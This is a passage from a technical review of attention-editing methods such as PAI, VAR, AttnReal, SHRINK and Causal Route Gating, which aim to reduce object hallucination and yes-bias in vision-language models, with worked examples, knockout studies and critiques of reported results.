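To match the full text-to-image transfer, which has a gain of 4, an experimenter would move 0.15 from the system tokens to the image, which is only 19% of the system mass. The image mass is then 0.20 in both conditions, and they differ only in which group the attention came from. The experimenter has to set the fraction $t$ separately for each head and position. Some heads will need a $t$ above one, which means the source group has less attention than the amount to be moved. The experimenter then has to reduce that amount or leave those heads out of both conditions.

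Comparing two recipients is harder because the same transfer can give them different gains. Moving 0.15 from the system tokens gives the image a gain of 4 but the text a gain of only 2. Giving the text a gain of 4 takes 0.45, three times as much system attention. An experiment can match both the mass moved and the gain only if the two recipients start with equal masses, so it seems best to run one version that matches each. A third option is to match the size of the change in the head's output. If the source tokens also lose attention in proportion to their weights, moving a mass of $\delta$ changes the output by $\delta(\bar v_R - \bar v_S)$, a vector whose length depends on the values as well as the weights.

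### Raising image scores before the softmax

PAI, short for "Pay Attention to Image", edits scores rather than weights. Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, developed it after noticing that models often repeat a hallucinated object when they get only the text written so far and no picture. At the position that predicts the next word, PAI raises the score of every image token:

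$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \alpha\,|s_{ij}| \quad \text{for } j \text{ in the image}$$

The recommended $\alpha$ for LLaVA-1.5 is 0.5. Suppose every image token in the example head has a score of 4. The scores rise to 6, which multiplies the image's terms in the softmax by $e^2$, or about 7.4. After normalisation, the image mass rises from 0.05 to 0.28, or 5.6 times its original value. The system mass falls from 0.80 to 0.61 and the text mass from 0.15 to 0.11, so the question loses about a quarter of its attention even though the formula changes only the image scores.

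Because PAI raises each image token's score by half its absolute value, a score of −4 rises to −2, while a score near zero hardly changes. The rise from −4 to −2 multiplies the token's weight before normalisation by 7.4, the same factor as for a score of 4. An image token that the head almost ignores can therefore get as large a boost as one that matches its query well. Adding 5 to every score in a head leaves its normal attention unchanged but changes the effect of PAI, because the boost depends on each score's distance from zero. Chan and colleagues describe PAI as scaling by 1.5 before the softmax, which is true only of positive scores. *PAINT* (2025) criticises PAI for boosting all image tokens regardless of their importance, which can amplify noise.

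PAI edits only the layers in which the attention sink has already formed, which it detects from the similarity of hidden vectors. It also runs the model a second time without the image and computes the final prediction as $\gamma$ times the normal one minus $\gamma - 1$ times the image-free one, with $\gamma = 1.1$. This penalises words that the model would have written even without the image.

The main test was CHAIR, which checks descriptions of photographs for objects that the photographs don't contain. The share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with at least one such object fell from 46.6% to 24.8%. On POPE, which uses one-word answers, average accuracy rose from 84.76% to 86.13%. The CHAIR result depends steeply on $\alpha$, as one would expect from a setting that acts through an exponential in many layers at once. The share was 42.4% at 0.4, 24.6% at 0.5 and 7.8% at 0.6, and at 0.7 Liu,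 Zheng and Chen stopped the test because the responses had become unbalanced. The F1 score, which also penalises descriptions for omitting objects that are present, fell from 76.9 at 0.4 to 62.6 at 0.6. At $\alpha = 0.1$, with the image-free subtraction still running, the share was 47.4%, no better than without PAI, so the subtraction alone can't explain the improvement.

In an appendix, Liu, Zheng and Chen compare PAI with adding 1.0 to every image token's attention score, which keeps the ratios of attention among image tokens the same. Adding the constant raised the share of descriptions with hallucinated objects from 46.2% to 52.8%, while PAI lowered it to 23.4%. They conclude that it is better to increase each score in proportion to its original size. But adding 1.0 multiplies the image's softmax terms by only 2.7, so the two methods differ both in how much attention they move to the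 image and in how they divide it among image tokens. Separating these effects would require testing a series of constants.

PAI also has a drawback that CHAIR does not measure. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) found that PAI makes models repeat themselves, such as by mentioning the same docked boats in consecutive sentences. One of PAI's own showcase descriptions, of a park bench, twice mentions both the bench's central position and the greenery behind it. A description that repeats the same few objects has fewer chances to name a wrong one.

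### Recycling attention from sinks

In their masking test, Kang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 performed almost as well with its image sinks masked. If the attention on those sinks is surplus, it might be more useful on other image tokens. They based a more selective method, Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR), on this idea.

VAR first identifies the sinks in each layer. A token counts as a sink if one of the known sink coordinates of its vector is at least 20 times the root mean square of all coordinates. VAR then selects heads that appear to read the picture. A head qualifies if it gives at least 0.2 of its attention to the image, and if at least a share $\rho$ of that falls on image tokens that are not sinks. Kang and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.5 for hallucination tests, 0.8 for general tests and 0.9 for tests of visual detail and spatial relations. In the selected heads, VAR takes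 a fraction $p = 0.6$ of the sinks' attention as a budget $\Omega$ and shares it among the set $N$ of image tokens that are not sinks, in proportion to their weights:

$$\Omega = p \sum_{j \in \text{sinks}} a_{ij}, \qquad a'_{ij} = a_{ij} + \Omega\,\frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{m \in N} a_{im}} \quad \text{for } j \in N$$

VAR multiplies the attention weights of these tokens by $1 + \Omega/A_N$, where $A_N$ is their total attention weight before the change. Text tokens that are not sinks keep their weights. VAR does this at every text position, including the generated words, in all layers except the last.

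The budget draws on every token with the extreme coordinates, including the start token as well as the image sinks. For example, a head with 0.50 of its attention on the start token, 0.05 on image sinks, 0.25 on other image tokens and 0.20 on ordinary text is selected at $\rho = 0.8$. Its budget is 0.33, of which 0.30 comes from the start token and 0.03 from the image sinks, and attention on the other image tokens rises from 0.25 to 0.58. The selection rule makes such a split likely, because at $\rho = 0.8$ the image sinks can hold at most a fifth of a selected head's image attention. In selected heads, VAR may therefore mostly move part of the attention on system tokens to image tokens. The masking test blocked only image sinks, so it provides little evidence about the part of the budget that comes from the start token.

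The improvements are consistent across six models but mostly small. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, POPE accuracy rose from 84.76% to 85.87%, and the share of descriptions with hallucinated objects fell from 45.0% to 43.2%, a far smaller drop than with PAI. The score on MMVP, a hard test of visual detail, rose from 3.3 to 9.3. For the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, POPE accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.2%. Kang and colleagues chose the settings using a tenth of the questions in some tests and then scored the method on all the questions, which gave it a slight advantage over the unedited models.

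Without head selection, LLaVA-1.5 7B could no longer produce usable answers and scored zero on all three tests in the comparison. POPE accuracy was 85.9% when Kang and colleagues gave the attention budget to image tokens alone, 85.3% when they split it between image and text, and 70.0% when they gave it all to text. They infer that the text already gets enough attention. However, this comparison used heads chosen for their attention to the image, and those are probably the worst place to amplify text.

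### Taking attention from the text

AD-HH, a 2025 method by Yang and colleagues, reduces attention to text in the heads that they found contribute most to object hallucination when a model describes photographs. According to Chan and colleagues, AD-HH sets all text attention in these heads to zero whenever it exceeds 40% of the total after the softmax. It leaves the system and image weights unchanged rather than renormalising them, so the image contributes a larger share of a smaller output.

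Because AD-HH uses a threshold, a head with a text mass of 0.41 loses all its attention to text, while one with 0.39 is unchanged. AD-HH does nothing to the example head, whose text mass is 0.15, or to any head with more than 60% of its attention on the system tokens, even if all the rest goes to text. Anyone who uses AD-HH as a baseline should count how often heads cross the threshold. This probably happens more often in long descriptions, where the text group includes all the words generated so far, than after a short yes/no question.

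Those generated words are the target of AttnReal, which Tu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Reallocation*, proposed after observing that attention to earlier output grows during a description while attention to the image shrinks. AttnReal splits the text group in two and leaves the user's question alone. Among the generated tokens, it treats any token with more than $T/n$ of the attention as a sink, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the sequence and $T$ is normally 1. It multiplies the weights of these sinks by a factor $\alpha$ below one and divides the freed attention $\Delta$ equally among the $n_v$ image tokens:

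$$a'_{ij} = a_{ij} + \frac{\Delta}{n_v} \quad \text{for } j \text{ in the image}$$

Equal shares make this a different kind of edit from VAR. Suppose the output sinks hold 0.20 in a head with an image mass of 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.7$, AttnReal frees 0.06, which adds about 0.0001 to each of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens. The image mass rises to 0.11, but the image's contribution does not simply grow by a factor of 2.2. It becomes

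$$0.05\,\bar v_{\text{img}} + 0.06\,\hat v_{\text{img}}$$

where $\bar v_{\text{img}}$ is the average weighted by attention, as before, and $\hat v_{\text{img}}$ is the plain average over all patches. More than half of the image attention now has nothing to do with what the head was looking for. It may still help, since a plain average carries some information about the scene as a whole.

On CHAIR, AttnReal cut the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's descriptions with hallucinated objects from 47.0% to 30.6% and raised the F1 score from 77.1 to 78.3. A stronger setting cut the share to 23.0% with an F1 score of 77.3, while PAI reached 29.6% with an F1 score of 76.0. Tu and colleagues tuned AttnReal's strength to match a rival on one score and then compared the other, but they ran the rivals at their default settings, which somewhat favours AttnReal. Qwen2-VL's share also fell, from 30.0% to 21.0%, at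 an equal F1 score. As the strength increases further, the F1 score drops because the model mentions only the most prominent objects.

AttnReal can't affect the first word of an answer, because there are no output tokens yet to take attention from, so it doesn't change a one-word "yes" or "no". Tu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't suit very short responses.

### Keeping or changing the ratios among the remaining tokens

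A change to one token's score alters that token's weight and the common denominator, and nothing else. The ratio between any two other tokens is

$$\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{im}} = e^{s_{ij} - s_{im}}$$

in which the denominator has cancelled. However far an experimenter lowers the start token's score, the patch with the chair keeps the same attention relative to the patch with the wall, and the image keeps the same attention relative to the question. An edit to the sink alone can make a head's output larger, but cannot direct the head to a better part of the picture. The other methods give up some of these ratios:

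| Edit | Ratios among image tokens | Ratio of image to text |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering only the sink's score | Kept | Kept |
| Proportional redistribution of system attention | Kept | Kept |
| Pairwise system-to-image transfer, shared by weight | Kept | Raised |
| VAR | Kept, except for sinks | Raised |
| PAI | Changed | Raised |
| AttnReal | Made more equal | Raised |

If an edit in the first two rows improves a model's answers, the improvement can't come from better selection within the edited layer. Later layers may select differently, though, because their inputs have changed.

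In *Beyond the Sink Token*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) asked whether the sink also affects how the other tokens compete for attention. They started from the idea that a sink draws attention through its key. When they copied the sink's key to another token in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, that token's attention rose from about 0.02% to between 3% and 5%, but copying the sink's value had almost no effect. Other tokens' keys point partly in the same direction as the sink's key or partly in the opposite direction. The method SHRINK, published in November 2026, reduces the component along this direction in every key.

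It uses one sink per model, the most-attended token of the prompt template before the image. The causal mask makes this token's key $k_s$ the same for every picture and question, so SHRINK needs no labelled data to find its direction, $u = k_s / \lVert k_s \rVert$. Any other key splits into a part along $u$ and a remainder:

$$k_j = (k_j \cdot u)\,u + k_j^{\perp}$$

SHRINK removes a fraction $\beta$ of the first part from every key that the current position can see, including the sink's own:

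$$k'_j = k_j - \beta\,(k_j \cdot u)\,u$$

The value vectors stay as they were in the edited layer. Since the score is a product of query and key, removing the same fraction from the query instead would give identical scores. The change in the relative attention of two tokens $j$ and $m$ is then

$$\Delta \log \frac{a_{ij}}{a_{im}} = -\beta\,\frac{q_i \cdot u}{\sqrt d}\,(k_j - k_m)\cdot u$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.3 and $q_i \cdot u/\sqrt d$ is 2, and that one image token has a component of 1 along the sink direction while another has −1. The log ratio of their attention weights changes by −0.3 × 2 × 2 = −1.2, so the first token's attention relative to the second falls to 30% of what it was. If the query points away from the sink's key, the effect reverses. SHRINK makes this edit only while the model generates its answer, and only in heads that give at least 20% of their attention to the image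 or at least 20% to the question and answer options.

Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on nine test sets while the models reasoned step by step. Average accuracy rose by 5.1 points for LLaVA-OneVision-7B (from 49.9% to 55.0%) and 2.7 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but only 0.8 points for Gemma-3-4B and 0.5 points for the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It rose most on tests of spatial relations.

These experiments have better controls than most of this research. On five of the nine sets, editing every key raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by 3.9 points, and editing only the sink's key raised it by 2.4, with the strength tuned separately for each. More than half of the gain therefore didn't require changing the ratios among other tokens in the edited layers. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two versions did about equally well. In a separate run on all nine sets, shrinking keys along random directions changed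 LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by less than half a point, while shrinking them along the sink direction raised it by 4.6 points. Shrinking them along the average query direction, which attracts attention even more strongly than the sink's key, raised it by 2.5 points. The amount of attention moved didn't predict the gain either. Gemma's image attention rose more than Qwen2.5-VL-3B's, but its accuracy rose less.

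It is less certain how much of LLaVA-OneVision's gain comes from better vision. The scoring counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't finish or didn't state its choice in an accepted form. Without SHRINK, the model scored 42.6% on VSR, where each caption is either true or false. A score below 50% suggests that many answers failed on form, so SHRINK may have raised the score to 53.4% partly by making the model finish properly. A second experiment, with direct yes/no answers, is less exposed to this problem. Zhu and colleagues added edits along the sink direction to GIFT, an existing method that reweights tokens by their estimated importance. This version raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's average on three hallucination tests from 75.6% to 80.1%. The original GIFT reached 81.3%, so the sink direction can steer attention but was not the best way to do so for this model.

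### Changing what the sink contains

*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, November 2026) changes the sink's content instead of its share of attention. The first token normally attends only to itself, so its vector is the same for every prompt, yet later tokens give it much of their attention. The method lifts the causal mask for this token in one layer while the model processes the prompt. The token's output in that layer becomes an average over the whole prompt, $o_0 = \sum_j a_{0j} v_j$, and in later layers its key and value depend on the picture and the question.

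The information does reach the first token. Zhu and colleagues could use that token's vector to identify the right prompt among 500 in up to 68% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% for Qwen3-VL-8B. On MMStar and M3CoT, two tests of reasoning about images, BOS Summary beat the best of four alternatives by 0.7 to 2.6 points in all four multimodal models. On POPE, it came first in only one of the four. The choice of layer matters, and Zhu and colleagues chose it separately for each model and test, using a tenth of the questions, which they then excluded from the scoring.

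BOS Summary changes both the first token's content and the amount of attention it receives, because the new vector also produces a new key. Attention to the first token fell in every model examined, by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B. Most of the freed attention went to the question in that model and to the image in the Gemma models. The edit also removes the guarantee that system tokens contain no information about the image, so deleting attention to them would delete visual information too.

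## Choosing the layers, heads and positions to change

An attention edit that helps in a few layers can make the same model collapse when applied to all of them, so experimenters have to choose which layers, heads and token positions to edit. Knockout studies are a good guide to layers and positions because they show how far image information has travelled by a given layer.

### Following the image through the layers

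The model predicts its answer at the last position of the prompt. Image information can reach this position directly, if the position attends to the image tokens, or indirectly, if the question tokens attend to the image and the last position attends to the question. To find out which route a model uses, an experimenter blocks one of these connections in a window of neighbouring layers, measures how far the probability of the answer falls, and repeats this at each depth.

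The window has to span several layers because information blocked in one layer can often get through in the next. A small effect from blocking a connection late in the model doesn't rule out that the connection mattered earlier, since the information may have already crossed and each position carries its vector forward.

In a study of cross-modal information flow, Zhang and colleagues blocked attention in a window of nine layers at a time in LLaVA-1.5 13B, which has 40 layers. They asked about 5,500 questions of six types, such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", and kept only those the model answered correctly. When they stopped the question tokens from attending to the image, the probability of the answer fell by about 60% on average in layers 0 to 4. It fell again around layer 10, by about 21% for four of the six question types and less for the other two. Stopping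 the last position from attending to the question reduced the probability by up to 30%, mainly in the middle layers. Stopping it from attending to the image had almost no effect, except a slight one for questions like "In which part of the image is the dog?"

Zhang and colleagues separated the patches that contain the objects named in the question from the rest of the picture. The rest of the picture accounted for most of the first drop, and the named objects accounted for most of the second. Question tokens therefore seem to receive information about the general scene first and about the relevant objects a few layers later.

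Zhang and colleagues also converted the vector at the last position into word probabilities after each layer, a technique called the logit lens. The probability of the lower-case answer rose from almost zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle of the model. After layer 20 it fell, and the capitalised form replaced it. The model therefore often has its answer by the second half, where the layers are still changing the answer's written form.

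The size of the first drop is less certain than its location. Image tokens receive much more attention in the first few layers than in later ones, so part of the 60% drop may come from the amplification that knockout causes.

The choice of questions also limits what the study can explain about hallucination, because it traces information only when the model succeeds. Zhang and colleagues also left out most groups of simple yes/no questions, since the models did poorly on them. The one yes/no type they kept, with questions like "Are there either women or men that are running?", was one of the two question types with a weak second drop.

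### The question carries the gist, the image the details

*What's in the Image?* applied knockout to InternVL2-76B, a model ten times the size of LLaVA-1.5 7B, as it described about 80 photographs. GPT-4 listed the objects in the descriptions produced with and without knockout, and an F1 score measured how well the two lists matched. Because GPT-4 does not always match objects consistently, even harmless edits scored only about 0.8.

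When the generated tokens could not attend to the image in any layer, the score was still 0.4. For a picture of a black cat in a bathroom sink, the description still mentioned the cat and the sink but omitted the tap, the mouthwash and the toothpaste. When the question tokens could not attend to the image, the score was zero, even though the generated tokens still could. The model's output was either an apology for having no access to images or a phrase repeated endlessly. The model therefore needs image information in its question tokens to respond normally. Generated tokens may still be able to take information directly from the image. The zero score does not rule this out, because the outputs contained no description in which that information could appear.

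When the model could access the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of its layers, it still scored between 0.75 and 0.81. Blocking access after layer 40 had little effect. LLaVA-1.5 7B behaved similarly, but access in layers 4 to 20 accounted for most of its score.

A further experiment measured what image information the question tokens hold. The model read a picture with the request "describe the image", then answered yes/no questions from MME using only the stored vectors of the text around that request. Guessing would give 50%. The model was right 73.5% of the time about scenes and 72.5% about artworks, but only 56.7% about whether an object was present and 46.7% about colours. Adding the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention raised the last two figures to 91.7% and 80.0%. The text vectors from a generic request thus hold the gist of a picture but few of its details.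 A question that names a couch may store more about couches, since its tokens can attend to the part of the image that shows one.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, looked for where the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 hold details about an object. They chose pictures with one small object of a given kind and replaced some image tokens with an average image token, which removes their content but keeps a typical vector in place. The table gives the share of correct identifications that became wrong after the replacement.

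| Image tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those showing the object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The object and adjacent patches | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Those with the highest gradient scores | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Those with unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Information about an object is mostly in and around its own patches. In tests by Neo and colleagues, yes/no answers were the hardest to change. With the object and its surroundings removed, the model still said "yes" about half the time. They had kept only pictures in which covering the object with noise made the model miss it, so guessing from the scene doesn't obviously explain these answers. Traces of the object may have remained in more distant patches.

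Neo and colleagues then used attention knockout on 100 open questions such as "What is on the bed?" The model kept 82% of its original performance when the last position could not attend to the object and its adjacent patches in layers 15 to 24, and 67% when this connection was blocked in all layers. The direct route from the image to the last position matters more here than in the study by Zhang and colleagues, perhaps because the question does not name the object, so the question tokens do not specify what to attend to in the image. With only 100 questions, a difference of a few points between layer windows means little.

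### Models with a single gate

In some models, most image information passes through one token. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, compared two models trained from scratch to produce both text and images, Chameleon and Emu3, with four that build on an existing language model. In every model, a special end-of-image token follows the picture. Serra and colleagues stopped the text from attending either to this token or to all the tokens before it that represent the image:

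| Model and test | Unedited | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B, captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3, questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3, captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Replacing the end-of-image vector with one from a picture of a different animal changed Chameleon's answer to that animal in about 90% of cases, but had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision. The ability to generate images is not enough to make a model pass image information to the text through this single token, because Janus and VILA-U can generate images and do not rely on it this way. Serra and colleagues suggest that training from scratch and an image encoder that captures low-level features also contribute.

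In a model with such a gate, the result can depend on where the experimenter draws the boundary between token groups. If everything after the image patches counts as text, a text-to-image transfer in Chameleon takes attention away from the token that holds most of the image information. Attention alone does not identify the gate. In Chameleon's middle and late layers, the last image patch receives between 66% and 86% of the attention that text gives to the image part of the prompt, but its vector contains almost no information about what the picture shows. Blocking high-attention tokens one at a time is a first test for an unfamiliar model that takes little compute.

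### Late text tokens already hold image information

The token groups are named for their positions in the prompt, but by the later layers we can't infer what a vector contains from its position. The question tokens of a LLaVA model have absorbed image information by the middle layers, and image tokens also take on textual information. When Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to image tokens, 23.7% of the patches showing a large object decoded to the object's name in the best layer for each picture. That layer was on average the 26th of 33, counting the input as a layer. Serra and colleagues found that image and text vectors in LLaVA-OneVision start out in separate clusters and increasingly share clusters in the late layers.

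Text tokens can carry image information by the late layers, so raising attention to them there does not necessarily favor language over vision. Chan and colleagues took attention away from the system tokens in layers 25 to 32 and found that moving it to the text reduced the yes-bias more than moving it to the image. The text tokens may have helped because they held image information in a form that the last position could use, or because they held the exact wording of the question. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could block the question tokens from attending to the image around layer 10, where they pick up information about the named objects, and then repeat the late transfer. If the benefit disappears, it depended on image information.

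Kang and colleagues made the same transfer, giving text the attention taken from sinks, and accuracy on POPE fell. But they edited almost all layers, including those where the question tokens are still taking in information from the image, so their result does not contradict the one from the last quarter of the layers.

### Which layers to edit

Chan and colleagues divided the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B into four quarters and focused on the last, because earlier work had found the components responsible for hallucination there. They report that their tests on other parts of the model support this choice. They thought testing edits to single layers or heads would take too much computation. Their six paired test sets contain 42,609 prompts, so testing one edit in each layer would take about 1.4 million runs, and one in each of the 1,024 heads about 44 million. A search by layer would be practical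 with a sample of a few hundred prompts.

An edit to only the last quarter of the layers leaves the first 24 unchanged. The question tokens still take in information from the image normally, and the edit can change only how the model uses that information. Editing every layer also disrupts this earlier step, and later layers receive inputs that earlier edits have already changed. This probably explains why Chan and colleagues could move no more than about 30% of a group's attention before the model tended to break when they edited all layers, but could move all of it when they edited only the last quarter.

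Cheng and colleagues found a different best range for Causal Route Gating, which weakens the contribution of non-image tokens in selected heads. On the popular part of POPE, it worked best in layers 8 to 19 of LLaVA-1.5 7B and layers 10 to 24 of Qwen-VL-Chat, and less well in very early or very late ranges. On the same part of POPE, Chan and colleagues' late redistribution lowered accuracy from 87.97% to 87.80%. The best range depends on the edit and the test, so there is probably no single "hallucination layer". It seems wise to choose the range on separate questions and publish results for every range tried.

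Some papers count layers from one and others from zero, which can cause off-by-one errors. Layers 25 to 32 in Chan and colleagues' numbering are layers 24 to 31 in most software.

### Editing while the model reads or while it writes

A model processes the whole prompt in one pass, often called prefill, and stores the keys and values of every position. These stored vectors stay fixed while the model writes its answer one token at a time, so an edit at the image or question positions must happen during prefill. Such an edit adds little computation because it happens once, and it affects every word of the answer. An edit during generation changes only what the newest position takes from the stored vectors. It can adapt to each word, but it cannot supply image information that did not reach the question tokens during prefill. The description experiments with InternVL2 suggest that this is a serious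 limit.

When a model answers in one word, such as "yes" or "no", it predicts that word at the last position of the prompt, which it normally processes during prefill. If the code turns on an edit only after the first generated token, the answer will not change, and the experimenter may conclude that the edit has no effect. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by storing the rest of the prompt and then running the last position as a separate step.

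Chan and colleagues define their edit over all query positions in the chosen layers, so it could affect the answer in two ways. At the last position, it changes how much information the model takes from each token just before answering. At the question positions, it changes the representations that later layers can attend to. Running the edit at the last position alone, at the question positions alone and at both would separate these effects. In the final layer, only the edit at the last position matters, because no later layer attends to the other positions.

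Adapting to each word makes long answers slower to generate. Causal Route Gating runs the model twice for every token and computes a gradient in between, which raises the time per token from 61 to 139 milliseconds.

### Choosing heads by attention or by effect

Many methods, such as VAR, choose heads by their attention weights. This takes little compute, but it ignores the value vectors, so it can select a head that retrieves nothing relevant from the image or one that retrieves evidence against the answer the model is about to give. Cheng and colleagues instead estimate how each head affects the answer, repeating the estimate for every token.

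They start from the exact split described earlier, calling the image's part of a head's output the visual route and the rest the text route:

$$o = o_{\text{vis}} + o_{\text{txt}}, \qquad o_{\text{vis}} = \sum_{j \in \text{img}} a_{ij} v_j$$

The text route therefore includes the system tokens and their sink as well as the question, and each route has its own gate. For yes/no questions, the score to explain is $\ell = \log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})$. Writing $\ell(g_{\text{vis}}, g_{\text{txt}})$ for the score with the two gates of one head set to these values, the effects of removing each route are

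$$\Delta_{\text{vis}} = \ell(1,1) - \ell(0,1), \qquad \Delta_{\text{txt}} = \ell(1,1) - \ell(1,0)$$

A positive effect means that the route pushes the model towards "yes". The Visual Reliance Index compares the sizes of the two effects:

$$\text{VRI} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{vis}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{vis}}| + |\Delta_{\text{txt}}| + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A head with an index near zero affects the answer almost entirely through its text route.

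Measuring both effects exactly in all 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5 7B would take 2,048 extra runs per token. Cheng and colleagues estimate them from one run and one gradient. Let $G$ be the gradient of $\ell$ with respect to the head's output. If the score changed in a straight line as a gate closed, the effects would be

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{vis}} = G \cdot o_{\text{vis}}, \qquad \hat\Delta_{\text{txt}} = G \cdot o_{\text{txt}}$$

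The example head from earlier sections has a visual route of (0.20, 0) and a text route of (0.08, 0.38). If $G$ is (−1, 2), the estimated effects are −0.20 and 0.68, and the index is 0.23. In this head, the image pushes the output toward "no", but the other tokens push it more strongly toward "yes", so the head's net effect is toward "yes".

Cheng and colleagues checked the estimate against exact removal in 1,600 cases, using 50 questions and 32 heads for each. The correlation was 0.90 for the visual route and 0.86 for the text route, and the estimate got the signs of both effects right in 86.7% of cases. It was more accurate for heads with a low index, which the method edits, than for random heads.

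The method leaves a head alone if both routes push the same way. If they conflict, it weakens only the text route, and only in the $k$ heads with the lowest index in each kind of conflict:

| Visual route | Text route | Gate on the text route |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "yes" | Towards "no" | 0.5 to 1 |
| Towards "no" | Towards "yes" | 0 to 0.5 |

Heads with a lower index get a smaller gate. With a gate of 0.25, the example head's contribution towards "yes" would shrink by about 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.51. The method cannot help when both routes favour the same wrong answer, as in Cheng and colleagues' example of a pink banana that the image encoder itself represents as yellow.

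The rule weakens text that favours "yes" by at least half, but text that favours "no" by at most half. If the two kinds of conflict are about equally common and strong, the method shifts answers towards "no" whatever the picture shows. Weakening the text route also weakens image information, because in the middle layers, where the method works best, the last position receives much of its image information from the question tokens.

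### How well selection by effect works

A head's attention to the image only partly predicts its measured effect. On the popular part of POPE, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.58 between a head's image attention and the size of its visual effect. The effect was negative in 50.3% of cases overall, and in 51.5% of cases among the tenth of heads with the most image attention. They take this as a sign that heads which look highly visual often work against the decision. But a negative effect here means a push towards "no", which is the correct answer to half of the questions, so a well-functioning visual route could also produce a figure near 50%. Splitting the cases by correct answer would show whether the push is harmful.

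The reported improvements are large. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, average accuracy on POPE rose from 81.37% to 87.71%, and the share of descriptions with hallucinated objects fell from 52.8% to 34.2%. The descriptions also mentioned slightly more of the real objects. POPE accuracy rose from 84.25% to 89.92% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and from 83.17% to 89.74% for LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

The POPE gain for LLaVA-1.5 depends heavily on the baseline. Chan and colleagues measured 86.87% for the same unedited model, and against that baseline the improvement would be 0.8 points instead of 6.3. Cheng and colleagues' accuracy and F1 scores imply that their unedited model answered "yes" to only about 40% of the questions in the random part of POPE, compared with the 49.67% that Chan and colleagues measured. Random sampling of answers could produce such a gap, although Cheng and colleagues state that they normally pick the most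 probable word.

Some of the printed scores also cannot be right. On a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, F1 is lowest for a given accuracy when every error is a missed "yes". For the popular part of POPE, the table reports an accuracy of 88.40% and an F1 score of 86.54%, but that accuracy implies an F1 score of at least 86.9%. Two of the three results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B have the same problem. Cheng and colleagues also list a separate best $k$ for each part of POPE, and the 88.40% is the highest value in their search over layer ranges. If they made these choices on the test questions, the gain is somewhat inflated.

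In their ablation, editing only the heads whose text favours "yes" gave an average of 87.47%, and editing only those whose text favours "no" gave 87.31%. These edits push answers in roughly opposite directions, yet each produces nearly the whole gain. Something common to both may therefore be responsible, such as a difference in set-up between the edited and unedited runs. Running the full procedure with every gate set to one, and applying the same gates to randomly chosen heads, would help to test this.

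Anyone replicating the method also has to establish how many heads it edits. In the main description, the method selects $k$ heads for each kind of conflict, which gives 22 heads for $k = 11$. According to an appendix, it makes this selection in every edited layer, which could mean up to 264 of the 384 heads in layers 8 to 19.

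## Testing whether system attention causes the yes-bias

Researchers can edit attention to reduce hallucination and to test explanations of it. Chan and colleagues, at Saarland University and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, edited attention in layers 25 to 32 of LLaVA-1.5 7B to compare two explanations of the yes-bias. They released a preprint in January 2026 and published the study that July in the Findings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference.

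### Two hypotheses and their predictions

The image-centric hypothesis is that hallucination comes mainly from too little attention to the image. According to Chan and colleagues, PAI and most other methods that edit attention assume this. They propose instead the system-mediated hypothesis, that system tokens receive more attention than the model needs, which leaves too little for both the image and the text.

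They call a token group's attention insufficient if increasing its attention weights improves test scores. They call it functionally redundant if setting all its weights to zero leaves scores the same or improves them.

| Comparison | Image-centric prediction | System-mediated prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional redistribution from system or from text | Similar gains, since both raise image attention | Larger gain from system |
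| Pairwise transfers | System-to-image and text-to-image beat system-to-text | System-to-image and system-to-text beat text-to-image |

Chan and colleagues also removed system attention without renormalising, which they call ablation. If the yes-bias requires both too much attention to system tokens and too little to image and text, ablation alone should have little effect on it, because image and text get no more attention than before.

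Each of these edits applied to every head in the last eight layers and moved all of the source group's attention. For comparison, Chan and colleagues also ran PAI, AD-HH and an edit they call Image × 2.0. Image × 2.0 doubles image attention in the heads that Yang and colleagues had linked to hallucination in photo captions.

### Results in the last eight layers

Each cell in the table gives the result for the unedited model, then after ablation, then after proportional redistribution of system attention.

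| Test set (correct "yes" share) | Accuracy (%) | Paired accuracy (%) | Yes-rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF (34%) | 83.7 / 84.4 / 88.4 | 78.6 / 79.5 / 84.7 | 44.7 / 43.6 / 32.6 |
| HallusionBench (42%) | 45.6 / 45.7 / 53.3 | 9.8 / 10.0 / 19.1 | 89.8 / 89.3 / 59.6 |
| MME (50%) | 79.0 / 78.9 / 72.8 | 30.8 / 30.0 / 21.5 | 42.3 / 41.2 / 29.0 |
| NaturalBench (50%) | 60.2 / 61.0 / 66.0 | 21.6 / 23.0 / 34.6 | 85.7 / 84.6 / 66.7 |
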